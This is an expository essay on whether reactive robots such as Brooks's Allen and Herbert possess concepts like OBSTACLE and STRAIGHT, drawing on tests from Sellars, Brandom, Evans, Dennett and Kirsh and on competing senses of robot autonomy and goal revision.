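# Whether reactive robots have concepts, and what autonomy would require of them

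## What reactive robots, concepts and autonomy are

A small robot with two wheels can cross a room without touching the walls by following a few fixed rules. It has an infrared sensor at the front left, another at the front right, and a motor for each wheel. When the left sensor picks up a strong reflection, the right wheel slows and the robot turns right. When the right sensor does, the left wheel slows and the robot turns left. When neither sensor responds, both wheels turn at the same speed and the robot drives straight. Engineers call this a reactive robot because its actions depend directly on current sensor readings and a little internal state, and it does not plan using a model of the world. In *The Origins of Intelligence in Artificial Systems*, the roboticist Luc Steels (1995) described a group of similarly built robots that his laboratory had made from electronics and Lego bricks.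 Each had two motorized wheels and about a dozen sensors, including infrared sensors for obstacles.

It is unclear what, if anything, a robot like this knows about walls. Its rules contain a threshold for reflected infrared light but nothing that represents a wall. A sheet of white paper can make the robot turn just as a brick wall does, and a matt black wall may not make it turn. The engineer who chose the threshold had walls in mind and used the concepts OBSTACLE and STRAIGHT in designing the rules (capitals name a concept, as distinct from the word or the thing). The question of concept possession is whether the robot has those concepts too, or merely behaves in a way that the engineer describes with them. This question also bears on autonomy, because a robot that moves to new surroundings may need to change what it does, and perhaps what it pursues, and it is hard to see how it could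 do much of this without grasping what its rules were for.

Unlike a reactive robot, a planning robot combines its sensor data into an estimate of its surroundings and uses that estimate to plan a course of action before it moves. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) calls this the See-Think-Act cycle. In its example of a four-rotor drone, a detector processes about 30 camera frames a second, a three-dimensional map updates about twice a second, a planner produces new trajectories about ten times a second, and a flight controller makes about 200 corrections a second to keep the drone on its trajectory. The wall-avoiding robot has something like the flight controller, but no map or planner. In a behaviour-based robot, engineers divide the control into several task-specific behaviours that run in parallel, such as avoiding and wandering. Rodney Brooks built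 robots of this kind at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from the 1980s. Most behaviour-based robots are largely reactive, although a behaviour can keep a memory or a map.

### Four tests for having a concept

Philosophers and cognitive scientists have proposed several tests of whether a creature or machine has a concept. The concept RED is a convenient one to try them on.

The least demanding test for having a concept is reliable sorting. Something passes the test for RED if it responds in one way to red things and in another way to everything else, including things it has not encountered before. A sensor that tips red bottle caps into one bin and lets the others roll past would pass. The trouble is that too many other things would pass as well. The American philosopher Robert Brandom pointed out that iron responds differently to damp and dry air, since it rusts only in damp air,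 and nobody supposes that iron has a concept of dampness.

A harder test is whether the system can detect its own sorting errors. Suppose someone replaces the white lamp above the bottle caps with a red one. White caps now reflect mostly red light and land in the red bin. The machine's owner can see the mistake, but nothing in the machine registers it. To pass the test, the machine would need a second source of evidence about the caps, a way to compare it with the first, and some response to a mismatch, such as moving the cap or resetting the threshold. The philosopher Colin Allen proposed a similar condition for animals in the 1990s, under which an animal must detect some of its own errors and learn to discriminate better as a result.

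Müller (2000), in *Remarks on Concept Processing for Cognitive Robotics*, sketched how a robot might correct its own mistakes. The robot treats a rough match between a few features and a stored concept as a hypothesis, which a continuous process of "concept verification" confirms or refutes as more attributes come in. His example is a small predator that sits behind a rock and has classified itself as hidden from hawks. When two hawks attack, it has to correct what it had stored about the protection that rocks give. Müller described an architecture but no working robot, so his paper shows roughly what passing the test would take and leaves open whether any machine had passed. The test itself is also open to doubt, because a heating system with two thermometers can shut down whenever they disagree, yet it seems a stretch to credit it with the thought that one of the readings is false.

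Wilfrid Sellars, another American philosopher, required more than correction. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) he imagined John, who sells neckties in a shop that has just installed electric light. John says that a tie is green, but in daylight it turns out to be blue. In time he learns to say indoors that the tie looks green and to conclude that it is blue. On Sellars's view, John has colour concepts because he knows in which conditions he can tell a thing's colour by looking, and because he can give reasons for what he reports. The resulting test is whether the system draws inferences from its classification.

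Brandom, who built on Sellars, made the point with a parrot trained to squawk "that's red" only when a red thing is in front of it. The parrot may become as accurate as a human observer, but it does not infer that the thing is coloured or that it is not green, or accept "that's scarlet" as a reason for "that's red". Someone who has the concept RED can do all of this. The ability to infer also makes errors easier to find. If a person has called the same unchanged apple both red and green, and knows that red excludes green, they know that one of the reports is wrong. The difficulty for the inference test is choosing which inferences to require. Two people can share the concept RED even if only one of them believes that red berries are poisonous. Critics such as Jerry Fodor doubted that there was a principled way to distinguish the inferences that belong to the concept from those that only reflect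 beliefs about red things.

The strongest of the four tests is the generality constraint, from the British philosopher Gareth Evans's *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). It holds that whoever can think "a is F" can also think "b is F" and "a is G", given the concepts of b and G. Anyone who can think that the tomato is red and that the ball is round can also think that the ball is red and that the tomato is round. A thinker with concepts of *m* things and *n* properties can therefore form *m* × *n* simple thoughts, so ten of each give a hundred thoughts. Evans made an exception for combinations that make no sense. If a creature could manage the thought about the red tomato and none of the others, Evans would say that it had a single, unstructured response to red tomatoes and was not combining the concepts TOMATO and RED.

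An example in Müller's sketch illustrates the gap between inference and free recombination. His system already has the concept BIRD, with attributes such as "flies" and "lays eggs", and it forms the concept ROBIN by adding the attribute "has a red breast". With this attribute, the robot could tell robins from other birds and infer that the thing in front of it lays eggs. But the robot can use such an attribute only as a whole, so "red" is just part of a label, and the robot cannot use it separately to think about a red berry.

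Philosophers disagree about which test is enough largely because they want concepts to explain different things. Someone who studies learning in animals or infants wants to know why a creature treats a new case like the old ones, and the ability to sort things and correct some errors explains much of that. Sellars and Brandom wanted to explain what it is to make a claim that others can challenge. For Brandom, this means taking part in giving and asking for reasons, so creatures without language have no concepts in his full sense. Evans wanted to explain the structure of thought. Müller, who was thinking of robots and predators, took concepts to be older than language and was willing to assume that living beings generally have them.

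The dispute is partly over a word, but each side also has something to explain. Those who accept the sorting test have to say why the rusting iron fails it, and those who require inference or recombination have to say how animals without either find their way around so well. The usual answer is that perception gives these animals nonconceptual content, which is information about the world that guides a system even though the system lacks the concepts needed to state it. The choice of test also matters in practice. A machine that can only sort will keep sorting the same way after the lamp has changed or the reason for sorting has gone, while a system that can draw inferences at least has the means to work out that something should change.

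### Three senses of autonomy

The meaning of "autonomous" is at least as unsettled. Smithers (1997), in *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*, noted that the word had spread widely through artificial intelligence, robotics and artificial life (the field that builds and studies artificial systems with features of living things). Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, still found no commonly accepted definition, but they found that most uses share a concern with self-governance, which the word's Greek roots, *auto* (self) and *nomos* (law), suggest.

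In engineering, autonomy usually means working without an operator. Gammelli and colleagues define robot autonomy as the capacity to perceive the environment and act in pursuit of objectives without direct external guidance, particularly from human operators. Brooks used the word for robots that carry their power supply and computers on board. Froese and colleagues observe that many artificial agents and all organisms meet this standard almost trivially. Machines whose every response a designer fixed beforehand also qualify, including the wall-avoiding robot if it has a battery.

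A second sense of autonomy, closer to the Greek, is making one's own rules. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, take the ability to generate one's own goals to be what defines autonomy. They treat this ability as absolute and independence from others as a matter of degree, and they note that an agent can depend on another for a particular goal without losing its autonomy. If someone needs a neighbour's help to move a piano, moving it is still her own goal. The wall-avoiding robot needs nobody's help, but it made none of its rules. Nivel and Thórisson, in *Self-Programming*, give an engineering version of the same idea, defining autonomy as a process of self-programming.

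Some writers treat this kind of autonomy as a matter of degree. *Autonomy*, by the philosopher Michael Wheeler, builds on an analysis by Margaret Boden. On her analysis, an agent is more autonomous the more its past experience has shaped the mechanisms behind its behaviour, the more those mechanisms arise within the agent rather than from an external design, and the more the agent can reflect on them and modify them. A robot that learns could do well on the first criterion and still be unable to reflect at all.

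The third sense of autonomy is self-maintenance. Steels's Lego robots maintained themselves to a small extent, by sliding into a charging station to recharge their batteries. Steels (1995), in *When are robots intelligent autonomous agents?*, tied intelligence to whether a system's behaviour contributes to its self-maintenance. But people made the robots' wheels and batteries, and the robots could not make new ones. Some biologists and philosophers reserve autonomy for systems that constitute themselves, above all autopoietic systems, which continually produce their own components and boundary, as a living cell does. Froese and colleagues call this constitutive autonomy and distinguish it from behavioural autonomy, which a system can have even if a designer decided what it is and where it begins and ends.

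Luck and d'Inverno report in *Autonomy* that Steels also distinguished automatic systems from autonomous ones. An autonomous system must be automatic and also able to form and adapt its behaviour while it operates in its environment. By this standard, traditional AI systems and most robots were only automatic, because they ran without anyone steering them but remained under their designers' control.

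The wall-avoiding robot is automatic rather than autonomous, but a modified version is harder to classify. If someone carries the original into a room with matt black walls, it will bump into them all day. The modified version might lower its infrared threshold after every bump, so that weaker reflections trigger a turn. This robot adapts its behaviour on the spot, but it is less clear that it has escaped its designer's control, because the designer also wrote the rule for lowering the threshold. Ezenkwu and Starkey (2020), in *Technical Opinion*, instead distinguish autonomous agents from automatic ones by a list of attributes: perception, actuation, learning, context-awareness and decision-making. They regarded more advanced attributes, such as a system's ability to identify its own goals, as an unsolved challenge in 2020.

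### Four changes called goal revision

People say that a system has "revised its goals" to describe quite different changes. For example, a hospital's delivery robot might carry blood samples from the wards to the laboratory. Its makers have given it two final goals, which it pursues for their own sake: to deliver samples quickly and to avoid collisions. Anything it pursues as a means to either of these is a subgoal.

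When the lift is out of order and the robot takes the ramp instead, it changes its means but not its goals. Any robot that replans can do this, and calling it goal revision overstates it. When a fire door on the route has closed and the robot sends for a porter and waits, it has a new subgoal of getting the door open. For a while it pursues this subgoal as it pursues its other goals, and it can try several means to it, but it has no reason to get the door open once another route is available.

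Changing the weights is a deeper change, because it alters how the robot trades one given goal against another. Suppose the robot scores each route by adding the minutes it takes to a weight *w* times the number of collisions it expects, then picks the route with the lowest score. The main corridor takes 4 minutes with 0.2 expected collisions, and a back passage takes 7 minutes with none. With *w* = 10, the corridor scores 4 + 2 = 6 and the passage scores 7, so the robot takes the corridor. After the robot scrapes a trolley, a learning rule raises *w* to 20. The corridor now scores 4 + 4 = 8, so the robot takes the back passage. It still pursues only speed and safety, but it now gives safety more weight when the two conflict.

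Suppose the robot starts pushing stray wheelchairs to the side of the corridor. If it does this because a clear corridor makes for faster deliveries, clearing it is another subgoal, and the robot should stop when the hospital moves the laboratory and the route no longer passes that way. If it keeps going back to clear the old corridor, even though this interferes with its deliveries, and nothing its makers installed accounts for this, it has acquired a new final goal. Watching the robot may not be enough to establish that, because the clearing could be a leftover routine from when it was useful, or it might serve a broader goal the makers installed, such as pleasing the nurses.

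These distinctions change what it means for an agent to generate its own goals. The agents that Luck and colleagues describe have a fixed range of motivations of varying strength, which we can regard as innate. Greed, for example, may give rise to the goal of robbing a bank. In their example of a simple agent, safety gives rise to the goal of avoiding obstacles, and hunger grows while the agent goes without food and falls when it feeds. These motivations function as final goals, although Luck and colleagues would not call them goals, since greed by itself specifies no state of affairs to bring about. Such an agent produces new subgoals, and the weights on what it pursues shift with its internal state. It counts as autonomous on their definition without acquiring a new motivation. Wheeler also requires a fully autonomous agent to be able to take new desires and values into the set that governs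 its life, in light of its experience and evidence. The delivery robot could satisfy Luck and colleagues' definition by deciding for itself to get the fire door open, but it would still fall short of Wheeler's.

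## Allen, a robot that avoids obstacles by adding up forces

Allen was the first robot that Rodney Brooks's group at MIT built on his principles. It kept clear of objects and people, wandered about, and headed for distant parts of a room. It did more than the wall-avoiding robot, which has two sensors and a few rules and may seem too simple to settle anything about concepts. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks 1990) describes Allen's control program in enough detail for a reader to follow a sensor reading to the motors and look for anything along the way that might count as the concept OBSTACLE.

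Brooks was reacting against planning robots. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) describes three early ones: Shakey at the research institute SRI, the Cart at Stanford and Hilare in Toulouse. They were extremely slow, mainly because perceiving their surroundings and building a model of them took a lot of computing time. They worked in rooms where almost nothing moved, yet shadows that shifted with the sun confused the Cart about its position. Brooks left the model out. He held that the world is its own best model, always complete and up to date, and that a robot has to sense it appropriately and often enough.

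### How the layers fit together

Brooks called his design the subsumption architecture. The engineer builds the control program in layers, each of which links sensors to motors and produces a working behaviour. Once the first layer runs well, the engineer adds a second on top without rewriting the first. Each layer consists of small finite state machines, programs that are always in one of a few states and change state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. The machines share no memory and communicate only by messages along fixed connections, which Brooks called wires.

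A higher layer takes control by tapping into a wire in a lower one. It can inhibit the wire, which briefly blocks the messages there, or suppress it, which also replaces them with the higher layer's own. The machine at the far end treats the replacements as if they came from the usual source. In the version Brooks described in 1990, either effect lasts two ticks of the robot's clock, which was about 0.08 seconds in most of his robots. A higher layer therefore has to keep sending messages to stay in control, and if it stops, the lower layer gets its wire back when that time runs out. In the earlier version Brooks first used for Allen, the programmers had to specify longer periods.

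Allen's first layer kept it from hitting things. Its sonar sensors measured distance by sending out pulses of sound and timing the echoes. The program treated each echo as a force pushing the robot away from the direction the echo came from. An echo from distance *d* produced a force of *k*/*d*², where *k* is a constant, so halving the distance made the push four times as strong. The layer added up the forces as vectors (quantities with a strength and a direction), and if the total passed a threshold, the robot moved in that direction. With only this layer running, Allen stayed in the middle of a room until someone approached, and then the robot moved away.

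The first layer also had a halting reflex, which stopped the robot when it was moving forward and something was right in front of it, but still let it turn on the spot. Adding up forces was not enough because the total could push the robot towards an obstacle. For example, if *k* is 1 and there is one box 0.5 m in front of the robot and another 0.4 m behind it, the pushes are 4 backward and 6.25 forward. The total is 2.25 forward, so without the reflex the robot would start driving at the box in front.

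The second layer made Allen wander. Every ten seconds or so it picked a random direction, added this to the pushes from the sonar, and sent the result to the motors in place of the first layer's total. If it picked straight ahead with a strength of 5 while the sonar pushes came to 4 backward and 1 to the right, the result would be 1 forward and 1 to the right, so the robot would veer 45 degrees to the right. The second layer suppressed the first layer's output but still used its pushes, which is why Brooks wrote that it had "subsumed" the avoidance behaviour. The halting reflex continued to work as before.

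The third layer used the sonar to look for distant places and tried to steer the robot toward them. Its heading replaced the random one, but the program still added the pushes from the sonar, so the robot often strayed off course. The third layer detected this with odometry, which estimates a robot's movement from the turning of its wheels. If it had picked a spot 5 m straight ahead and the robot had gone 2 m forward and 1 m to the right while avoiding someone, the spot would now be 3 m forward and 1 m to the left. The layer would then send a new heading about 18 degrees to the left of the original, which it could calculate without any information about the obstacle.

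### A wall, a person and a false echo

Suppose *k* is still 1, only the first layer is running, and the sonar picks up two returns, one from 0.5 m straight ahead and the other from 1 m directly to the left. The first gives a force of 1/0.5² = 4 backward, and the second gives a force of 1/1² = 1 to the right. These forces are at right angles, so their total has a strength of √(4² + 1²), or about 4.1. It points about 14 degrees to the right of straight back, since the tangent of that angle is 1/4.

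The reading of 0.5 m might have come from a wall, a person, or a false echo, such as a pulse from another robot's sonar that arrived when an echo from 0.5 m would have. In all three cases, the reading contributes a backward force of 4, and the robot moves in the same direction. A wall may produce a larger total force than a person because it is wide enough to return echoes to several sensors, but a row of people would do the same.

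The total also contains less information than the separate returns. If Allen stands midway between two cabinets, each 0.5 m away, it gets a push of 4 from each side and the total is zero, as it would be in an empty hall. An engineer who could see only the total would not know whether anything was nearby.

Some controllers track obstacles individually. In the lecture slides *Attractor dynamics approach to vehicle movement generation*, Schöner describes a "symbolic" approach in which obstacles and targets are objects that keep their identity over time. This approach requires perceptual systems that can pick out and measure these objects. His "sub-symbolic" alternative is meant to avoid that requirement. Allen's first layer does not connect an echo from a chair with another echo from the same chair a second later.

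Tom and Jerry, two toy cars from the same laboratory, needed even less. Brooks reports that each had four infrared sensors, which detected only whether something was within a set distance, and that the whole three-layer program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. The third layer drove the car towards moving things and the first kept it from hitting them, so the car chased them but stayed a little way back. The two layers worked independently, and no part of the program treated one thing as both a target and an obstacle, though someone watching could say that the car did.

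### Driving straight

The same question arises for the concept STRAIGHT in a simpler program. Dalhousie University's *The Programming Environment and the Thymio II Robot*, a tutorial for a small two-wheeled robot, tells students to make it go straight by running both motors at the same speed. The program only sets two variables to the same number, though a student needs to know what going straight is to see the point of doing so.

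Now take a robot whose wheels are 0.4 m apart. Its program commands both wheels to run at 0.5 m/s, but the right wheel delivers only 0.49 m/s. The robot then follows a circle that curves to the right. If the radius is *R*, measured to the midpoint between the wheels, the left wheel follows a circle of radius *R* + 0.2 and the right wheel one of radius *R* − 0.2. Both go round in the same time, so their speeds are in proportion to these radii:

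0.5 / (*R* + 0.2) = 0.49 / (*R* − 0.2)

This gives *R* = 19.8 m. The curve is slight, but after 20 seconds the robot has turned about 29 degrees and is 2.4 m to the right of its original line.

The robot detects no error because its program sends both motors the same command and never checks the result. Counting each wheel's turns would reveal a weak motor. But if wear on the right tyre has made that wheel 2% smaller, the counts will match and the robot will still curve.

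A compass would let the robot in the example correct its course. Brooks's later robot Toto had one, and used it to keep a rough estimate of its position. The robot in the example turns right by about 1.4 degrees a second. Suppose it stores its compass reading when it sets off and slows the left wheel whenever the reading has drifted more than a degree to the right. It will make its first correction in less than a second and stay close to a straight line. It meets part of the error-detection test because it measures how far it has turned from its course and acts to reduce the difference.

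But it detects a difference between two compass readings. If it passes a steel radiator that deflects the compass, it will steer a curve to keep the reading constant and once again register no error. A gyroscope could expose that mistake, and further instruments could expose others. They would make the robot better at holding a heading, but wouldn't enable it to use straightness for anything else. Someone who has the concept STRAIGHT can see that a row of cones is straight, or work out that a straight path across a field is shorter than a curved one.

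### What the robot's success is evidence for

The argument that such robots owe their success to their designers' concepts can be put in three steps:

1. Allen's rules, together with its sensors, its motors and its surroundings, explain why it avoids obstacles. The explanation does not require Allen to have the concept OBSTACLE.
2. The concept does appear in the designer's specification. The designer used it to decide what Allen should do, to choose rules that would achieve this, and to judge whether they had worked.
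3. Therefore, Allen's success in avoiding obstacles is no evidence that Allen has the concept.

The same argument applies to STRAIGHT and the two equal motor commands.

The conclusion depends on the principle that an observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Someone who knows Allen's program and surroundings can predict that it will turn away from a wall, and adding that Allen has the concept OBSTACLE makes the prediction no more certain. Seeing Allen turn away therefore gives them no evidence that it has the concept. Someone who has never seen the program could reasonably take the avoidance as weak evidence, because people also avoid walls and people have the concept, but they would lose that reason once they read the program.

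Premise 2 is meant to answer the objection that it would be a strange coincidence for a machine to act so much as if it understood obstacles if no understanding were involved. The designer's understanding was involved, and it explains why the robot's movements fit the concept. This answer would be weaker for a robot that had formed its own categories, since no one might have specified them.

A critic might object that, by the reasoning in premise 1, walking round a chair would be no evidence that a person has the concept OBSTACLE. Nerve cells and muscles presumably explain how the person does it, and that explanation need not mention concepts either.

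I think the best reply is to accept this about walking round chairs, which people can do while thinking about something else. The evidence that a person has the concept of an obstacle comes from other things she does, such as warning a friend about the chair, moving it before a party, and realizing that a locked door across town will be an obstacle too. An account of her nervous system would have to explain how the same knowledge guides all of these, and that would explain what it is for her to have the concept. Allen has no such range of abilities for an account of its program to explain.

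The argument does not establish that Allen lacks the concept. If a pupil copies a correct proof from the blackboard, the copy is no evidence that she understands it, but she may still understand it. To show that Allen lacks the concept, we need one premise about what having it requires and another that Allen does not meet that requirement.

With Allen we can at least check the second of these by reading the program. Nothing in it corrects a mistaken response to an echo by finding out whether anything was there, draws a conclusion about the thing that returned the echo, or combines OBSTACLE with other concepts. Allen therefore lacks the concept if having it requires any of these abilities. It does better on the sorting test, since it responds differently to near and distant things, but it is sorting echoes. A smooth wall at a slant can reflect the pulse away from the sensor, and then Allen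 does not respond to the wall. It also responds to false echoes. If sorting is enough for having a concept, Allen has something closer to NEAR ECHO than to OBSTACLE.

### McDermott's renaming test

It is easy to find concepts in a program partly because programmers name its parts after them. The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned about this in 1976 and called such names "wishful mnemonics". Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his example of a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. McDermott objected that the researcher is assuming what they have to show. He advised calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

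*Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, recounts another of McDermott's examples. A program stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between an item called HAPPINESS and an item called STATE-OF-MIND. If the programmer renames the second item G1073, the link looks much less impressive. The essay then replaces all the suggestive names with random symbols. Nobody could then tell whether the program was about happiness, hamburgers or apples.

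Allen's program would hold up better. Suppose it contains a quantity called OBSTACLE-FORCE, and someone renames this G0034 and scrambles all the other names. An engineer with the robot in front of her could still trace G0034 back to the sonar and forward to the motors, and find that the robot moves away from whatever returns an echo, because the program's connection with its surroundings does not depend on the names. She could not recover the word "obstacle", though, because the wiring could be the same if the designer had wanted a robot that fled from predators or kept a polite distance from guests.

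Brooks himself uses several words that McDermott would have wanted to replace. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, he writes that Allen's second layer generates a "desire" to head in a random direction, and that the parts of Toto's program that stand for places become more active if they "believe" that the robot is there. By "desire", Brooks may have meant only the heading that the program generates every ten seconds or so. Mitchell considers the defence that such words are only shorthand, and replies that shorthand can still influence how experts think about their own systems. One of her examples is a remark by David Silver, the lead researcher on the Go program AlphaGo, that AlphaGo "thought it would win" only towards the end of a match.

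The renaming test can remove a bad reason for crediting a program with a concept, but it cannot show that the program lacks the concept. People have concepts even though their nerve cells have no labels.

### Whether the observer supplies the concept

Brooks was more guarded about representation. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991) he argued that each layer of his robots connects perception directly to action. *Brooks and a robot having a hug* (2013), a blog post about the paper, quotes him as saying that only the observer "imputes a central representation or central control". In his account, the robot is a collection of competing behaviours, and the coherent pattern emerges "in the eye of an observer".

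A vision program from Brooks's group made a robot follow moving things by switching between two unreliable routines, one that tracked a blob in the camera image and another that detected motion. The robot chased a black trash can on a string, a pink plastic flamingo and a grey notebook on a grey carpet. Brooks noted that the program had no notion of an identifiable object, although the robot appeared to an outside observer to follow one.

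In the passage about observers, however, Brooks denies only that the robot has a *central* representation. He also wrote that Allen had an "internal representation", in which every sonar return represented a repulsive force. The philosopher Vincent C. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, argues that Brooks's systems have as much or as little representation as traditional AI, and that the difference is the rejection of central control. This seems right about Allen. The forces carry information about where echoes come from, and that information guides the robot, so the forces are reasonable candidates for nonconceptual content.

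An observer who attributes a concept to a robot may still be right, just as people are usually right when they attribute the concept OBSTACLE to one another. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks accepted that an observer can legitimately talk about a robot's beliefs and goals even though the robot manipulates no symbols. He cited Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, whose designers use a formal theory of meaning to specify a robot, then compile the specification down to circuits alone. On their theory, a machine's state carries the information that something is true if that thing is true whenever the machine is in that state.

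For example, a designer might specify that the robot must halt when it knows that an obstacle is no more than 0.5 m ahead. The compiled robot could contain just a circuit that stops the motors when an echo returns within 2.9 milliseconds, the time sound takes to travel 0.5 m and back. If false echoes never occur and only obstacles return echoes, the circuit carries the information that an obstacle is near. If false echoes do occur, it carries only the information that there is an obstacle or a false echo.

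This gives observers a standard that they can fail to meet, so some attributions of concepts are better than others. But the standard is too coarse to establish that a robot has a particular concept. In a building where all obstacles are solid bodies that reflect sound, and nothing else returns an echo, the circuit equally carries the information that there is an obstacle, a solid body or a sound reflector ahead. These are three different concepts, and the circuit doesn't distinguish between them.

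*Brooks*, a set of course notes from the University at Buffalo, raises a different objection. It argues that memory, reasoning and taking advice all require concepts, and therefore representations. Allen's three layers neither reason nor take advice, so the objection does not undermine Brooks's account of Allen. Like David Kirsh's criticism, it concerns the limits of Brooks's method.

### The intentional stance

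The same notes equate Brooks's remark about observers with the "intentional stance" of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking this stance towards something means treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it can perceive, and what it ought to want, given its needs or purpose. Then we predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. In Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way really has beliefs, and there is no further fact about whether it does. Brooks, however, thinks the observer adds something that the robot does not have.

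On Dennett's view, having a concept is nothing more than being usefully described as having it. If it is useful enough to describe Allen as avoiding what it takes to be obstacles, then Allen has the concept OBSTACLE. This would block the step to the third line of the argument above. In that step, we treated having the concept and avoiding obstacles as separate facts, and asked whether one made the other more likely. For Dennett, avoiding obstacles is part of having the concept, so it counts towards Allen having it even after we have read the program. A defender of the sorting test could say much the same.

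We can test how useful the attribution is by comparing it with the force rule. The following predictions are for Allen with only its first layer running and *k* set to 1.

| Situation | Prediction if Allen sensibly avoids what it takes to be obstacles | Prediction from the force rule and halting reflex |
|---|---|---|
| A person stops 0.5 m in front | Moves away | Moves straight back |
| A false echo arrives from 0.5 m in front | Moves away, having been misled | Moves straight back |
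| Returns from 0.5 m ahead and 1 m to the left | Moves away from both | Moves 14 degrees to the right of straight back |
| Boxes 0.5 m in front and 0.4 m behind, open space at the sides | Leaves by one side | Is pushed towards the front box until the reflex stops it |

The attribution predicts Allen's behavior well in the first two cases, and correctly but vaguely in the third. It is wrong in the fourth, where a sensible agent that recognized two obstacles would leave by the side but Allen does not. A defender can reply that Allen, like people, is not perfectly rational. That is fair, but we can predict how Allen will fall short of rationality only by going back to the force rule, which already gave us the other three predictions.

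Dennett was aware that his stance could be applied too easily. We learn nothing new about a lectern by saying that it believes it is in the best place in the room and wants to stay there. Someone who has Allen's program learns little more by attributing beliefs and wants to Allen, since the force rule is short and predicts more than the attribution does. There is no such short rule for a person crossing the same room, and if we stopped thinking about what she believes and wants, we would lose most of our ability to predict what she does.

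This comparison seems to make concept possession depend on how much the observer knows. A visitor who has never seen Allen's program would predict its movements better by treating it as avoiding obstacles than by guessing at random, while the programmer would not need to treat it that way. Dennett's answer was that the patterns the intentional stance picks out exist in the behaviour whether or not anyone needs them to make predictions. If so, the visitor and the programmer can agree that Allen's movements show a real pattern of avoidance.

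They would still have to say which concept the pattern involves. They would predict the same movements whether they credited Allen with OBSTACLE, PREDATOR or NEAR ECHO. Dennett accepted a similar point about thermostats. A thermostat could be connected to something other than a heater without any change inside it, so there is little to make its states about temperature in particular. He thought fewer interpretations remain possible as a system gains ways of perceiving and acting on the same thing. Allen's first layer has one way of perceiving obstacles and can only move away from them or stop. There would be more reason to credit Allen with OBSTACLE if it could also push a light box aside, or remember that a doorway was blocked and take another route.

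## The can collector and the household robot: what concepts would add

In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks describes Herbert, the second robot from his laboratory. Herbert wandered about until it found a soda can, picked it up and carried it back to where it had started. A laser scanner picked out objects shaped like soda cans, infrared sensors let the robot follow walls and go through doorways, and a compass kept track of its direction. Herbert picked up cans more than 100 times in tests, and in one final demonstration it did the whole job.

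Herbert's program kept no information for longer than three seconds, and its behaviours sent each other no messages. The behaviour that found cans drove the robot until its arm was in front of one, but did not signal this to the arm. The arm's program started the arm when it detected that the wheels had stopped turning. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can and the arm would draw back just as if the robot had found it. Herbert got home by fixed rules, such as turning left after going south through a door. The gap between its fingers determined whether it followed the outbound rules or the homeward ones. Brooks remarked that Herbert appeared to plan paths and build maps, although it did neither.

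In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh asked what a robot like this would gain from concepts. He was responding to Brooks's claim that perhaps 97% of human activity needs none. Kirsh agreed that people can walk, juggle and tie their shoelaces without concepts. He argued that a machine without them could collect cans but would make a poor household robot.

### The red streak and the coffee cup

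Kirsh imagined a can collector whose hand starts to move when the camera image stops flowing past and shows a streak of red. These cues work well where the only red things within reach are Coke cans. They don't work for a white coffee cup, even though picking up a cup is much the same task. Kirsh called such small perceptible details "microfeatures", and a can and a cup may differ in almost all of them. Both are light, rigid and narrow enough for a hand to close around, but nothing in the program corresponds to that. An engineer can add another layer for cups and another for glasses, but each time the engineer, not the robot, recognizes what the new object has in common with the old ones.

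Herbert's hand would do better than the one Kirsh imagined, because the beam between its fingers responds to a cup as well as to a can. But Herbert uses its laser scanner to find can shapes, so it might never drive up to the cup. The grasping reflex also works on different objects only because it doesn't distinguish between them, so the hand would close on a full cup of coffee as readily as on an empty can.

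On Kirsh's account, having a concept means being able to find something that stays the same across many contexts and use it in thinking about other things. Someone with the concept RED can recognize what a red apple and red paint have in common, wonder whether a third thing is red, and consider what would be true if it were. The same goes for thoughts about individuals, so anyone who can judge that 5 is prime must be able to make other judgements about 5, such as that it comes after 4. This is close to Evans's generality constraint, but Kirsh adds that the thinker can consider combinations that are not actual. Kirsh thought that chimpanzees certainly have concepts, that dogs may have elements of them, and that praying mantises have none.

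Concepts also let a creature respond to things it cannot perceive. In Kirsh's example, a child may refuse to hit a dog because it would hurt the dog, although the child cannot see the dog's capacity for pain. A robot that could think about cups in this way might infer that a full cup will spill if it tilts.

The coffee cup, however, shows only that the can collector needs more abstract information, which it could have without any concepts. To pick up an unfamiliar object, a robot needs to estimate the object's centre of mass, find opposing points to grip, and guess its weight from the look of its surface. Kirsh acknowledged that representations of these properties need not be conceptual. They are more abstract than a red streak and apply to cups and cans alike, but the robot might be able to use them only for grasping.

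### When perceptible cues are enough

Kirsh called an activity situation-determined if perceptible cues are enough to determine a good next action without reasoning. His main example is a jigsaw puzzle. The player looks for corners and edges that might match, and if five pieces seem possible, trying one in the gap shows which detail matters. With practice, the player learns to look for that detail immediately. The player doesn't have to work out the whole shape of every piece or think several moves ahead, because one correct placement never spoils another.

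This kind of activity succeeds when the surroundings contain enough cues to settle what to do now, the agent can easily detect those cues from where it is, and no move that looks good leads to a trap or dead end later. The jigsaw puzzle meets these conditions. Engineers can often find such cues for a particular task. Kirsh suggested that a robot might recognize doors by a top right corner and a bottom left corner in a suitable arrangement. That would work as long as the robot stayed upright and encountered only that kind of door.

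He listed five kinds of activity that do not meet these conditions:

- dealing with other agents, which often requires predicting what they will do
- responding to things beyond the reach of the senses, such as a danger that has not yet arisen
- understanding a situation from an objective point of view, as when someone follows a new recipe or takes advice
- solving problems, such as how many sheets of paper will wrap a parcel
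- creative activities that no stimulus dictates, including much of language and musical performance

Making tea for guests involves several of these. Pouring and stirring may need only perceptible cues, but someone has to work out how many cups to put out, whether there is enough tea, and how to load the tray so that nothing spills or falls on the way to the parlour.

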